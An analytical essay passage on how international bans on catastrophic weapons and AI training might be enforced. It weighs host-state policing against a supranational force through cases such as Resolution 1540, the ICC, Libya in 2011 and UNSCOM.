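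Three days later, in *The Federalist 16*, Hamilton predicted how such enforcement would go. Several states would usually break the rule at once and unite in self-defence. A large state could win over neighbours that had obeyed, or call in a foreign power. The first such war would probably end the union. Hamilton thought it more likely, though, that the obedient states would decline to fight and stop obeying too, so that "the guilt of all would thus become the security of all". Earlier confederacies had rarely tried force except against their weaker members. Enforcers of the nuclear ban have behaved similarly, and none has tried to disarm a nuclear-armed state by force.

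Hamilton wanted national laws to act on citizens through national courts. He considered the objection that a rebellious state could obstruct these laws too. He replied that state officials can defeat a law that needs their help by doing nothing and making excuses, but they have to resist other laws openly, which is dangerous unless judges and the public take their side.

Later American history partly supports Hamilton. In 1794 farmers in western Pennsylvania attacked the collectors of a federal whiskey tax. President Washington sent almost 13,000 militiamen, the resistance collapsed, and no state fought for the farmers. But in 1861 eleven states resisted openly, with the support of their judges and most of their white citizens, and the war that followed killed more than 600,000 soldiers. Hamilton had conceded that no government could always prevent feuds on that scale.

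An international body that tried to arrest people inside a country would be in a weaker position than Washington was. Its success would depend on local judges and citizens, who are probably more loyal to their own government.

### Bostrom's two gaps

Hamilton was mainly concerned with unpaid contributions, which a union can survive for years. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if an invention made mass destruction easy, for example if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In his view, two gaps in how humanity governs itself leave it exposed to such inventions.

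| Gap | What is missing | Catastrophe it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive policing inside states | A reliable way to stop every individual or small group from doing something almost everyone condemns | A few people destroy cities or release a deadly pathogen |
| Governance between states | A reliable way to make governments cooperate when their vital interests are at stake | A weapon rewards whichever state strikes first, or many countries profit from an activity that ruins the climate |

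Preventing some dangers requires closing both gaps. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single government that refused to police its citizens would endanger everyone else.

To close the first gap, police would have to stop almost every attempt at mass destruction. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder even if certain to be caught. At one in a million, there would be about 8,300 such people worldwide. If each tried once to destroy a city and police stopped 99.9% of them, about eight would still succeed.

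Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what enough policing might look like. Everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, which Bostrom calls a "freedom tag" (he says the Orwellian name is intentional). AI analyses the recordings as they arrive. When it detects something suspicious, an officer looks at the video and can question the wearer or send an inspector, a drone or a rapid response unit.

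He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output. That comes to almost $1.2 trillion a year for today's population. He does not predict that the price will fall that far, and he doesn't say how much of the money would pay for the people who respond to alarms.

Bostrom also warns that such a system could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority suppress unusual ways of life. If a bad ideology captured a world government, there might be no rival left to show that something better was possible. Stronger control at home could also make war between states worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments' power to tax and conscript. But a catastrophe might come with only hours or days of warning, so governments could not wait for a clear threat before building the system. Bostrom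 admits that a system kept on standby would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", and he does not say whether the protection is worth the danger.

Bostrom says little about these drawbacks in his paper because he considers them well known. In a 2018 blog post on a draft, the economist Robin Hanson objected that if Bostrom looks for new benefits of stronger government, he should look equally hard for new harms. Hanson also had not yet seen data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, and quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend either. He worried that, as lawyers say, "bad cases make bad law".

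The lack of a trend is good evidence against a steady rise in the danger up to 2018, but weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, because one invention could suddenly raise the danger. Hanson's point about extreme cases is harder to answer. If an unlikely catastrophe can justify universal surveillance, the unlikely but permanent tyranny that surveillance might allow should count too. The rule for air strikes had the same defect when it left out the chance of starting a war.

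### Rules that make the host state act first

Existing regimes against catastrophic weapons leave most policing to the host state. In February 2004 A. Q. Khan, who had supplied Libya's centrifuges, confessed on Pakistani television. Two months later the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from private groups, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* notes that the resolution does not require sanctions or other enforcement mechanisms.

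By November 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members had reported on the steps they had taken or planned to take to implement Resolution 1540, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025). Only 39 had submitted a voluntary action plan. These reports and plans are weak evidence of whether police would find a hidden laboratory. In March 2026 the United States had to brief the Council on the committee's work because members had not agreed on that year's committee chairs, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026).

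The Chemical Weapons Convention also relies on national law. Each member must make the treaty's prohibitions binding on people in its territory and on its citizens abroad. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) reports that 166 of 193 members had passed some legislation by July 2025, but only 130 had covered all the basic measures, which include criminal penalties. The other 27 had passed no legislation or had not reported any, and only nine of them answered the OPCW's latest request for information. Members supply these figures themselves, so the actual situation may be worse.

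Japan's experience shows why such laws matter. In 1994 the religious cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin at a compound near Mount Fuji and killed eight people with it in Matsumoto. That November a police laboratory identified traces of sarin in soil from near the compound. Japan had excellent police, but they were wary of investigating a religious group, and no law specifically banned making sarin. The police planned a raid for 22 March 1995, but on 20 March the cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Parliament banned sarin the following month.

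The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for genocide, war crimes and similar offences, follows a rule called *complementarity*. Under this rule, states have the first right to investigate, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators. The court may take a case only if no state is genuinely dealing with it. If a state has already opened a case, the court's judges must find that state "unwilling or unable" to carry it out. A state is unwilling if, for example, it holds a sham trial to protect the accused, and unable if, for example, its national courts have collapsed.

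Guinea shows both the value and the weakness of this rule. In September 2009 its soldiers massacred more than 150 people at an opposition rally. ICC prosecutors kept pressing Guinea to hold its own trial, and in 2024 a Guinean court convicted the former military ruler, Moussa Dadis Camara. The country's new military ruler pardoned him eight months later. That November an ICC deputy prosecutor made his fifth visit to Guinea to ask for further progress, according to another page by Parliamentarians for Global Action.

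The ICC had 125 member states in January 2025, according to the United Nations' *Facing Threats, Attacks, Coercive Measures, International Criminal Court Remains Key*. Many have not passed the laws they need to cooperate with it. *Twenty Years of the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* (Birkett, 2019) found that few Asian members had fully written the court's founding treaty into national law.

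The court has half of what Hamilton wanted, since its law applies to individuals, including presidents, but it has no officers to arrest them. In November 2025 its president said that 33 public arrest warrants were outstanding, according to TRT World's *ICC urges member states to enforce arrest warrants for war criminals* (2025). Mongolia, a member of the court, did not arrest Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, when he visited in 2024, although the court had a warrant for him. But a host can act quickly. In March 2025, after former president Rodrigo Duterte's family had fallen out with his successor, Philippine police arrested him and put him on a plane to The Hague the same day.

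### American proposals for AI

The leading American AI companies are private, so their host state could stop a forbidden training run with a court order and a few officers. It has no law for that purpose yet. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which was law on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

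Three US proposals differ in how early the government could act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. By then the company has finished training, so someone could already have stolen the model or misused it inside the company. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

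Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, went further on training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants to place evaluators inside the leading companies and let government block risky training runs. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it is supposed to restrain.

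Evaluators inside a company would make response times much shorter. A three-day training run is too short for most outside inspections but long enough for someone in the building to raise an alarm. This arrangement would not cover a Chinese developer, and it would not stop the American government if it wanted the forbidden model for itself.

### When the host cannot act

When a government wants to stop a violation but lacks the laws, laboratories or police, outsiders can supply them. Under Resolution 1540, 46 states and 20 organisations have offered such help, and a United Nations meeting record mentions 33 requests from 24 states. The work is slow. Costa Rica, a stable country on good terms with the UN, was still holding workshops on its action plan in April 2026, 22 years after the resolution.

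Assistance can include force if the host agrees. Somalia's government could not stop the pirates on its coast, so in 2008 it let foreign navies pursue them into its waters, with the Security Council's approval. Kenya and the Seychelles tried many of the suspects. Recorded attacks by Somali pirates fell from 237 in 2011 to 15 in 2013, although armed guards on merchant ships were probably responsible for much of the decline.

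### When the host will not act

Pakistan pardoned Khan the day after his confession, put him under house arrest and never let foreign investigators question him directly. Nobody forced Pakistan to do otherwise, because it had nuclear weapons and the United States needed its help in Afghanistan.

Other governments have sent troops or aircraft into a country whose government would not act, and have justified this with the *unwilling or unable* doctrine. The doctrine borrows the ICC's words but concerns war rather than trials. It holds that a state under attack from a private group may use force against that group inside another country, without that country's consent, if the host government is unwilling or unable to stop the group. The United States relied on this doctrine in September 2014, when it justified to the UN its bombing of the Islamic State in Syria.

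The doctrine's legal standing is disputed. Supporters say that the right of self-defence would mean little if armed groups were safe behind a border. The legal scholars Elena Chachko and Ashley Deeks counted about ten states that had expressly endorsed the doctrine by 2016. Opponents, including Mexico and Brazil, say that Article 51 of the UN Charter does not mention it and that powerful states will use it against weak ones. In 2005 the International Court of Justice rejected Uganda's claim of self-defence for its invasion of Congo, because Congo was not responsible for the rebels' attacks. The judges left open whether a large enough attack by a private group could justify force in self-defence.

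Even if the doctrine is sound, it is poorly suited to enforcing a technology ban. It concerns groups that have attacked or are about to attack, while a group still building a weapon has attacked nobody. A raid on its laboratory would usually be preventive, and most lawyers would reject it for that reason alone.

Hamilton also objected that when a state failed to pay, it was often impossible to tell whether the cause was "disinclination, or inability", and that this uncertainty would invite partiality and oppression. The doctrine treats unwilling and unable hosts alike, although an unable host needs help and an unwilling one may warn the violator.

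Deeks has proposed that a state should normally ask the host to deal with the threat, and give it time to do so, before using force. Suppose a private group in Arden is about to finish a banned pathogen. If Arden's government is willing, its police have a 95% chance of stopping the group. If it is secretly protecting the group, asking it gives the group a warning, and a foreign raid afterwards has only a 20% chance. A surprise raid has a 70% chance either way. Asking first is then better when the government is more than two-thirds likely to be willing:

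0.95 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.7

Including the risk that a raid starts a war lowers the threshold. In 2011 the United States raided Osama bin Laden's house, near Pakistan's military academy, without asking Pakistan first, because American officials feared that someone would warn him. Pakistan protested but did not fight, though it might have reacted differently to a raid on one of its own laboratories.

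### When the host is the violator

If the government itself runs the forbidden project, its police will protect it. Outsiders then have to coerce the state with sanctions, threats and air strikes, which produced mixed results in Iraq, North Korea and Iran. Hamilton's distinction no longer offers them a way to avoid the risk of war.

Syria has been both a violator and a willing host. Under Bashar al-Assad, its government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention but kept using chemical weapons. According to FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington research institute, the treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021. The penalty was mild, given that the government had killed people with nerve gas, and it did not make Assad disclose the rest of his weapons.

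After Assad fell, the new government asked for help. On 15 June 2026 it expanded Syria's declaration to include sites, munitions and materials that Assad had hidden, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. Eighteen months of cooperation had uncovered weapons that years of pressure on Assad had not. SNHR notes that 19 of the 26 questions inspectors had raised were still open. The OPCW nevertheless restored Syria's voting rights in July and approved plans to destroy some of the newly declared stock (Hiru News, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026).

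### Comparing the two enforcers

| | Host-state police | Supranational force |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours, once the government gives the order | Days or weeks, unless the force is already in the country |
| Local knowledge | Officers know the language, the companies and the roads | Staff may know the technology better but need local guides |
| Legitimacy | Usually high at home; foreigners may doubt that it is trying | Higher abroad if many states control it; people at home may see an invasion |
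| Corruption | The violator may bribe or employ the officials who should stop it | A local violator has less influence, but powerful members may have too much |
| Risk of war | Very low | Low with the host's consent, high without it |

International bodies can be corrupted. A 2005 inquiry found that more than 2,000 companies had paid kickbacks or illegal surcharges to Iraq's government under a UN programme meant to exchange oil for food. Powerful states can also pressure international officials directly. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on ICC judges and prosecutors after the court issued a warrant for Israel's prime minister, according to UN News' *International Criminal Court* (2025).

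On balance, a willing host's police are better than a supranational force at almost everything, and such a force would add little where the host is willing. It would matter most where the host refuses to act, which is also where sending it is most likely to start a war. It might still defeat a weak government quickly, but using it against a nuclear power would be no safer than using a national army.

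The argument for an outside force is that a violator can choose where to work. Suppose a group tries once in each of 193 countries, and each country has an independent 99% chance of stopping it. The chance that every country succeeds is 0.99^193, or about 14%. If an outside force stopped nine in ten attempts that the hosts missed, the chance of stopping them all would rise to about 82%.

### Mixed designs

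Most workable arrangements divide the job between states and an international body. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declare their sites and police their own citizens, and international inspectors from the OPCW check the declarations. They had carried out 3,518 inspections related to chemical weapons by August 2025, according to UNIDIR (2026), a UN research institute. But OPCW staff cannot open an investigation into alleged chemical weapons use on their own initiative. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) says that only the member states can take decisive action. They can demand a challenge inspection, for example.

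Guatemala tried a closer partnership, in which a UN-backed commission worked with Guatemalan prosecutors from 2007 to investigate organised crime and corruption. The prosecutors took the cases to Guatemalan courts. In 2015 the commission's evidence helped force President Otto Pérez Molina to resign, and police arrested him the next day. The foreign staff made the investigations independent, and the commission didn't need an army because it could rely on Guatemalan police and judges. But the next elected president, Jimmy Morales, refused to renew its mandate after it began investigating him, and it closed in 2019. A technology treaty could avoid the need for renewal by making such a mandate permanent, though a president could still expel the staff.

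Another possibility is to give the host a deadline. Suppose a banned laboratory is ten days from success when it is detected, and an outside force needs eight days to reach it and close it. If the force has to wait three days for the host before it starts preparing, it will finish on day 11, a day too late. If it prepares during those three days, it can finish on day eight, or turn back if the host's police have already closed the laboratory.

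A deadline also reduces the need to guess the host's motives. The treaty could allow outsiders to enter if the site is still operating after 72 hours, whatever the reason. A host that only lacked the means to close the site could then let them in, while one that was protecting the laboratory would have to resist openly, as Hamilton wanted. The members would still need a force to send. The standing UN force that planners proposed after 1945 does not exist, so the troops would probably come from a few powerful countries, and the host would have to trust them to leave afterwards.

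## Why a force that can strike any facility has other uses

Whoever supplies the troops to enforce a ban, other governments will want them to do that one job and nothing else. A treaty can try to ensure this with a *narrow mandate*, a legal authority to use force for one listed purpose and no other. Critics object that a force able to do this job everywhere could do a great deal else. Their argument has five steps:

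1. To stop any violation anywhere, a force must be able to find any site, get past any defence, act before resistance can organise, and defeat the strongest state.
2. None of these abilities depends on what is inside the building.
3. The force could therefore use them against a parliament, a port or a television station.
4. A mandate limits what the force may do, but it leaves what the force can do unchanged.
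5. Orders and commanders can change much faster than a country can build defences, so every government has to plan for what the force can do.

The fifth step is too strong as it stands, because governments also judge intentions. Canada could not stop an American invasion, yet it has left its border with the United States almost undefended for more than a century. But in 2025 President Trump repeatedly said that Canada should become the 51st American state. Few people expected him to send troops, but a Canadian government that did expect it would have had no time to prepare. It is reasonable to trust a neighbour's intentions while they stay friendly, but a ban on a catastrophic technology may have to last for generations, and intentions can change in that time.

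### Four abilities and their other uses

To find a hidden laboratory, analysts have to look at many buildings that are not laboratories. They would need satellite images, electricity records, intercepted messages and informers. The same material could show where an opposition party meets, who is talking to a journalist, or how far a government will give way in trade talks. In an early example, Iraq complained that American intelligence had used UN inspectors to spy on its government.

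The means to *get past defences* can likewise be used against other targets. A bomb that can reach a buried centrifuge hall can reach a command bunker at the same depth. Air defences usually protect a whole region, so an enforcer that destroys them to attack one enrichment plant exposes everything nearby. In June 2025 the United States attacked three nuclear sites in Iran. Eight months later the United States and Israel used much the same capabilities against Iran's armed forces and leaders.

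*Speed* requires troops close to the target and a commander who can send them without a long debate, and a coup requires both. In December 1979 the Soviet Union had troops in Kabul at the invitation of Afghanistan's president, Hafizullah Amin, and some of them were guarding his palace. On the evening of 27 December, Soviet forces stormed the palace, killed Amin and seized the main government buildings.

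An American disarmament plan of 1962 would also have made resistance harder to organise. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965), a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, examined the plan's implications. Governments would have kept only forces for internal order, and inspectors would have watched even those. Countries would have had to announce major troop movements and accept observation posts at ports, railway centres, river crossings and air bases. These posts could reveal that a country was about to invade its neighbour, but also that it was about to resist the UN force.

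A force able to defeat the strongest state could make that state close a laboratory, and could just as easily make it give up a province or change its government. The force would also need power over industry because, as *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* points out, no state could be allowed to cripple it by withholding factories or supplies. Some readers of the draft suggested that states keep control of their arms plants, contracts and patents but use them only as agents of the world authority. The study replied that an agent is not autonomous, so the states would have lost their independence anyway.

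### The size problem

The New Republic's *America and International Organization*, written during the Second World War, argued that an international police force would be no more than "a traffic policeman or a truant officer" unless it included the great powers' own forces, in which case it would not need the unanimous support of other countries. Time's *Freedom from Attack* made a similar point about a confederation, whose members lend it strength and can withdraw it at any moment. It said that a world government with its own strength would have to be "the master of its members", able to tax and jail people directly.

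States differ greatly in strength, so a force built to overcome the strongest can easily overcome any other. Disarmament reduces the number of soldiers such a force needs, but also removes the alliances that might have resisted the force.

Suppose the strongest state has 100 units of military strength, all states together have 400, and the force needs one and a half times the strength of any state it fights. Now suppose every state cuts its forces to a twentieth of their original strength and keeps only police who cannot operate abroad.

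| | Before disarmament | After disarmament |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest state | 100 | 5 |
| International force | 150 | 7.5 |
| Most that could combine against the force in one place | 400 | 5 |

The force is now stronger than any opponent it could face, even though it is a twentieth of its former size and used to be weaker than a broad alliance. Governments could still revolt in many places at once, and the force might have too few soldiers to occupy all of those places. But it could defeat the governments one at a time, since none could help another.

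American policy accepted this. The *Foreword* to Bloomfield's collection describes a central force that was ultimately meant to supplant national military power. Planners could not avoid this outcome by leaving the great powers armed, because no force could reliably defeat a state with a large nuclear arsenal. An enforcer that must be able to stop *any* violation therefore has to wait for nuclear disarmament, and would then be dominant.

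### What makes a police force work

Two political scientists in Bloomfield's *International Force* (1963) questioned whether such a body would be a police force. Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist (a thinker who explains international politics mainly by the pursuit of power), argued in *The Political Conditions for an International Police Force* (1963) that a police force must be reliable and effective. A reliable force is loyal to the political authorities and shares their ideas of law and justice. Its effectiveness depends on its strength relative to likely lawbreakers.

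A city's police can usually meet both requirements. Most citizens obey most laws without being forced, and the few who don't are rarely organised, so a small force is enough. An international force might have to act against a country with a tenth of the world's people and the world's second-largest army. The force's members might also come from countries that disagree about whether the accused has done anything wrong.

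Morgenthau drew on the history of the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of German states. In 1757 its assembly sent an army against one of its members, Frederick the Great of Prussia, who had invaded Saxony. The army came from many small states, and some of its Protestant soldiers sympathised with Frederick. That November, Frederick defeated this army and its French allies at Rossbach in less than two hours, with about half as many men. The imperial army was unreliable and ineffective, although the Empire had a constitution, courts and several centuries of shared history.

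Morgenthau thought that an unreliable force could not be effective. That is true for the authorities it is supposed to obey, but a force that switches allegiance may still be very effective for whoever controls it next.

The French army came close to this in April 1961, when paratroopers, including a regiment of the Foreign Legion, seized Algiers to stop their government from giving up Algeria. The coup collapsed within days, largely because conscripts refused to join it, and the government then disbanded the mutinous units. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* cites the mutiny against writers who saw the Legion as a model for a world force. The Legion had French senior officers and served French purposes, yet part of it still mutinied. A world force of career volunteers would have no conscripts to resist a coup and no national loyalty.

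Stanley Hoffmann's *Erewhon or Lilliput?* (1963) asks what kinds of international force are compatible with the world as it is. He could imagine the United States supporting troops to separate the two sides in Angola or South Africa, but could hardly imagine it supporting an expedition against one of its own allies. He did not expect ambitious formal agreements to work until the international system had begun to change radically. On this view, a powerful common force would have to come after the political agreement that its supporters hope it will protect.

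Hoffmann also borrowed an objection from Inis Claude, a scholar of international organisation, that even a world government would face a rebellious group much as a national government faces a minority, not as it faces a lone criminal. Police can arrest a burglar without turning his neighbours against them, but minorities have territory, leaders and grievances, so a government that sends troops against one may start a civil war. Hamilton's warning about coercing states was similar.

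According to *Echoes of a Forgotten Past*, Morgenthau called a world state ultimately necessary in his textbook, *Politics Among Nations*, and readers have long been baffled by how this fits with his realism. The two positions are compatible because he thought a world state needed a world community, and he saw none in his own time.

### A prize worth fighting for

A force that is both reliable and effective would be influential, and Kenneth Waltz, another realist, argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that the more influential an agency becomes, the more others will want to control it. He called the prospect of world government "an invitation to prepare for world civil war".

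Economists use a simple model for struggles of this kind (it is not Waltz's). Several rivals spend resources to win a prize worth *V*, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. When *n* equal rivals each choose the best response to the others, together they spend

*V* × (*n* − 1) / *n*

Two rivals fighting over a prize together waste half its value, and five waste 80%. Halving the prize's value halves the waste. A force that can only close laboratories is therefore much less worth fighting over than one that can also overthrow governments.

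The struggle could begin before the force has fired a shot. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force*, following Schelling's 1963 article, notes that any force with a real function must have a strategy, and that the choice of strategy would become a central issue in world politics. The *Foreword* says the force's location could also be decisive, because a host country might seize the force. Louis Sohn suggested bases on islands such as Iceland, Malta and Ceylon. He also suggested a command committee of five or seven people, preferably from small countries, to avoid what he called "Caesar worship". The study doubted that small countries could supply enough experienced commanders, or that a committee would prevent the danger.

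Waltz may have overstated the violence. Parties regularly compete for control of powerful national governments, mostly through elections. They can accept defeat because a loss is usually temporary and the winner must respect their rights. Disarmed countries that lost a contest for control of the world's only army would need very strong reasons to believe the same of their own defeat.

In *Bounding Power*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney approaches the question of freedom by reconstructing an old tradition of republican thought. In this tradition, people are insecure under two extremes, anarchy, where nothing restrains their neighbours, and hierarchy, where nothing restrains their ruler. A world force that ended anarchy by creating hierarchy would therefore leave people insecure.

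In Deudney's account, restraints on violence can come from physical circumstances, such as mountains or primitive weapons, or from institutions that people build. A force designed to reach any site overcomes the physical restraints, so only institutions could restrain it. He has also described nuclear weapons as inherently despotic, because one person decides whether to use them, quickly and without accountability. An enforcer trying to stop a breakout that takes five days would tend to make decisions in the same way.

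Yet Deudney argues that liberty now depends on a mutually restraining world government, because technology has enlarged the area within which people need protection from one another. He objects to a monopoly of force that nobody can check, and the disarmed world in the table contains such a monopoly.

### Four replies

Defenders of a strong enforcer can point to constitutional states, whose police are powerful and mostly keep to their job. New York has more than 30,000 armed police officers, who could easily overpower the city council. They don't, which shows that step 3 of the argument establishes a possibility but not its likelihood.

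This is partly because someone more powerful can overrule the police. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower took command of the Guard and sent about a thousand paratroopers to escort the students in. Nobody could overrule a force stronger than every country in this way.

But the critics can't rest their case on this alone, because nobody stands above the American army either, and it has never overthrown the government. Its obedience comes from habit, divided control over money and command, and soldiers' loyalty to the constitution. In other countries, Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful. The reply to the critics therefore holds where a community already has strong political institutions, so it depends on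 Morgenthau's first requirement.

A second reply denies step 2 because some tools work only on special targets. The skills needed to neutralise sarin are no help in occupying a capital, and a device that shuts down AI chips cannot shoot anyone, although it could put pressure on a country whose banks use those chips. This reply works well for inspections, safe disposal and technical shutdowns, but it is much weaker for the intelligence, air superiority and fast troops that an enforcer needs when the host resists.

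Some early admirers of UN peacekeeping thought the force might need little strength because its moral authority would be enough. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* called this an exaggeration based on a single case, the lightly armed force between Israel and Egypt. Events two years later supported that judgment. Egypt asked the UN troops to leave in May 1967, they left, and war broke out in June. A force that depends on consent threatens nobody, but it also cannot stop a government that withdraws its consent.

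Critics of a world force also have to compare it with existing armies. The United States can already find and bomb most sites in most countries, and only its own politics and the fear of retaliation hold it back. For a weak country, an international force with published rules and several governments in command could well be an improvement, if it takes over work that a great power would otherwise do alone. The argument fails if the force replaces the great powers' armies, because China, Russia and the United States now restrain one another, and a single force would have no rival.

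The last reply is that having no such force may be worse. Suppose that without a strong force the world has a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe from a banned technology. The force cuts this to 0.2% but adds a 0.5% chance each year that someone captures it and uses it to rule. Over 50 years, the chance of either disaster is about 30% with the force and 40% without it.

On these numbers, the force would be worth having if a world tyranny were as bad as the catastrophe, but not if the tyranny were more than 1.6 times as bad, perhaps because nobody could ever end it. No one has data that could establish either the probabilities or how bad the two outcomes are relative to each other, so this reply can show only that a strong force might be justified.

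There are also options between an all-powerful force and none. Suppose a weaker force, able to deal only with private groups and small states, cut the yearly risk of catastrophe to 0.5% and had a 0.05% yearly chance of being captured and misused on a world scale. The combined risk would be 0.55% a year, lower than the stronger force's 0.7%. Most of the remaining risk would come from the great powers, which the weaker force could not stop.

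## Ways to keep an enforcer's power narrow

A weaker force is safer than an all-powerful one only if it stays weak and keeps to its task. Planners have proposed several restraints, but most also make the force slower or less able to defeat a violator.

### A written list of aims and targets

A treaty can list what the enforcer may attack and why. The list gives officers grounds to refuse an order that exceeds it and gives parliaments a standard for judging the operation, though it cannot physically stop a general. Governments can write it in advance, so it need not cause delay in a crisis. It does weaken enforcement somewhat, because a violator can move its work into a type of building that the list omits.

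An enforcer's power is easier to limit when its mandate specifies a target, such as the centrifuges in one tunnel, because anyone with access can tell when the enforcer has finished. If the mandate is only to keep Arden from getting a bomb, the enforcer can use that aim to justify ever wider attacks, like those on Iran in 2026. The MIRI draft forbids regime change to prevent this, but it lets the enforcer judge what the aim requires.

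### The mandate to protect Libyan civilians

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Muammar Qaddafi, and by mid-March his troops were approaching the rebel city of Benghazi. On 17 March the Security Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. The resolution, reprinted by the human rights federation FIDH, let states "take all necessary measures" to protect civilians under threat of attack. It excluded "a foreign occupation force of any form" and required states to report their measures to the UN secretary-general. It did not list targets, set an end date or define when civilians would count as safe.

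Some Council members noticed these gaps before the bombing began. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya* (2011), Russia's ambassador complained that nobody had said who would enforce the resolution or what the limits would be. India thought the Council had too little information. Brazil said the measures went beyond the Arab League's request for a no-fly zone and might harm the civilians they were meant to protect. Germany warned of a long war. China also had unanswered questions, but it let the resolution pass out of regard for the wishes of the Arab League and the African Union. France's foreign minister said there might be only hours left to act.

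French aircraft attacked two days later, and the advance on Benghazi stopped. On 28 March President Obama said that "broadening our military mission to include regime change would be a mistake", according to Common Dreams (2011). Less than three weeks later, Obama, Britain's David Cameron and France's Nicolas Sarkozy repeated in *Joint article on Libya* that their mandate was not to remove Qaddafi by force, but said NATO had to continue its operations as long as he was in power. In practice, the mission to protect civilians could now end only with a change of government.

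NATO took command on 31 March. It flew over 9,700 strike sorties, according to its *Last Air Mission of Unified Protector concluded* (2011). The Associated Press (2011) reported that the strikes destroyed about 5,900 military targets. Rebels took Tripoli in August. On 20 October NATO aircraft hit a convoy carrying Qaddafi as he fled, and rebel fighters captured and killed him.

Liam Fox, Britain's defence secretary during the campaign, later told a parliamentary inquiry that regime change was "never the objective" (House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2016). But the peaceful ending he thought would have been acceptable required Qaddafi to agree to a transition of power as well as to stop attacking civilians. Fox also acknowledged that Britain had "mentoring teams on the ground" and had helped the rebels to organise. Lord Richards, who had led Britain's armed forces,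 was franker at another hearing. He said one aim "morphed almost ineluctably into the other", because protecting civilians almost certainly meant confronting the regime (House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*).

Richards's account fits the events better. The leaders may have been sincere in March, and the words "all necessary measures" arguably covered everything they did. But the mandate did little to restrain them, because it could be stretched from defending one city to helping overthrow a government.

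The ban on an occupation force did hold. It was concrete, and everyone would have seen a breach. It was also easy to obey. Fox recalled "absolutely no appetite" in the government for sending combat troops, so Libya is weak evidence that such a clause would restrain an enforcer that wanted to break it.

The Libya campaign made later mandates harder to obtain. In October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a resolution condemning Syria's violence against protesters. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution Condemning Syria’s Crackdown* (2011), Russia's ambassador said that in Libya the demand for a ceasefire had turned into a civil war and the arms embargo into a naval blockade. The American ambassador called the comparison with Libya a ruse by governments that wanted to sell arms to Syria. Russian President Dmitry Medvedev complained that the resolution's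 sponsors had refused to rule out military interference, according to The Moscow Times' *Medvedev Defends Veto of UN Resolution on Syria* (2011).

Russia might have used its veto anyway, because it had a naval base in Syria. South Africa's position is better evidence of the damage. It had voted for Resolution 1973 but abstained on Syria, and it complained that states had gone far beyond the Council's mandates.

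### Limits on size, nationality and bases

A treaty can also deny the force heavy bombers, tanks or the transport to move a large army. Such a force could close a lightly guarded laboratory but could not conquer a country, and inspectors could count its equipment more easily than judge its intentions. But it would be useless against a well-armed violator, unless local allies supplied what it lacked, as Libya's rebels supplied the infantry that NATO did not send.

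Mixing nationalities makes it harder for one government to take over the force. Besides limiting each nationality to 3% of the force, Clark and Sohn wanted to bar citizens of the twelve most populous countries from the top command and keep bases out of those countries. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* objected that they offered no evidence that this would work. It preferred Schelling's idea of putting bases inside the large industrial countries, where the most dangerous violations would probably happen. A host country could cut off the troops on its soil if they tried to seize power, but also if they tried to stop it from cheating.

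Soldiers from many countries need a common language, compatible equipment and years of joint training, or they will respond slowly. Mixed staff also provide little protection if one country supplies equipment that nobody else can check, as happened with UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq.

### How American intelligence used UNSCOM

UNSCOM had a narrow mandate, a multinational staff and no troops. But governments lent it many of its experts, and it relied on American technology. In early 1999, newspapers reported that the United States had used it for two eavesdropping operations.

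The United States intercepted coded radio messages from Iraq's security services, which were helping to hide the weapons, at the request of UNSCOM, the UN's weapons inspection commission. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the Americans gave UNSCOM's chairman and his American deputy the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. The same services protected Saddam Hussein, and the messages reportedly helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes. Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, report that American officials described the intelligence as a by-product of inspections and denied using UNSCOM to try to overthrow the government.

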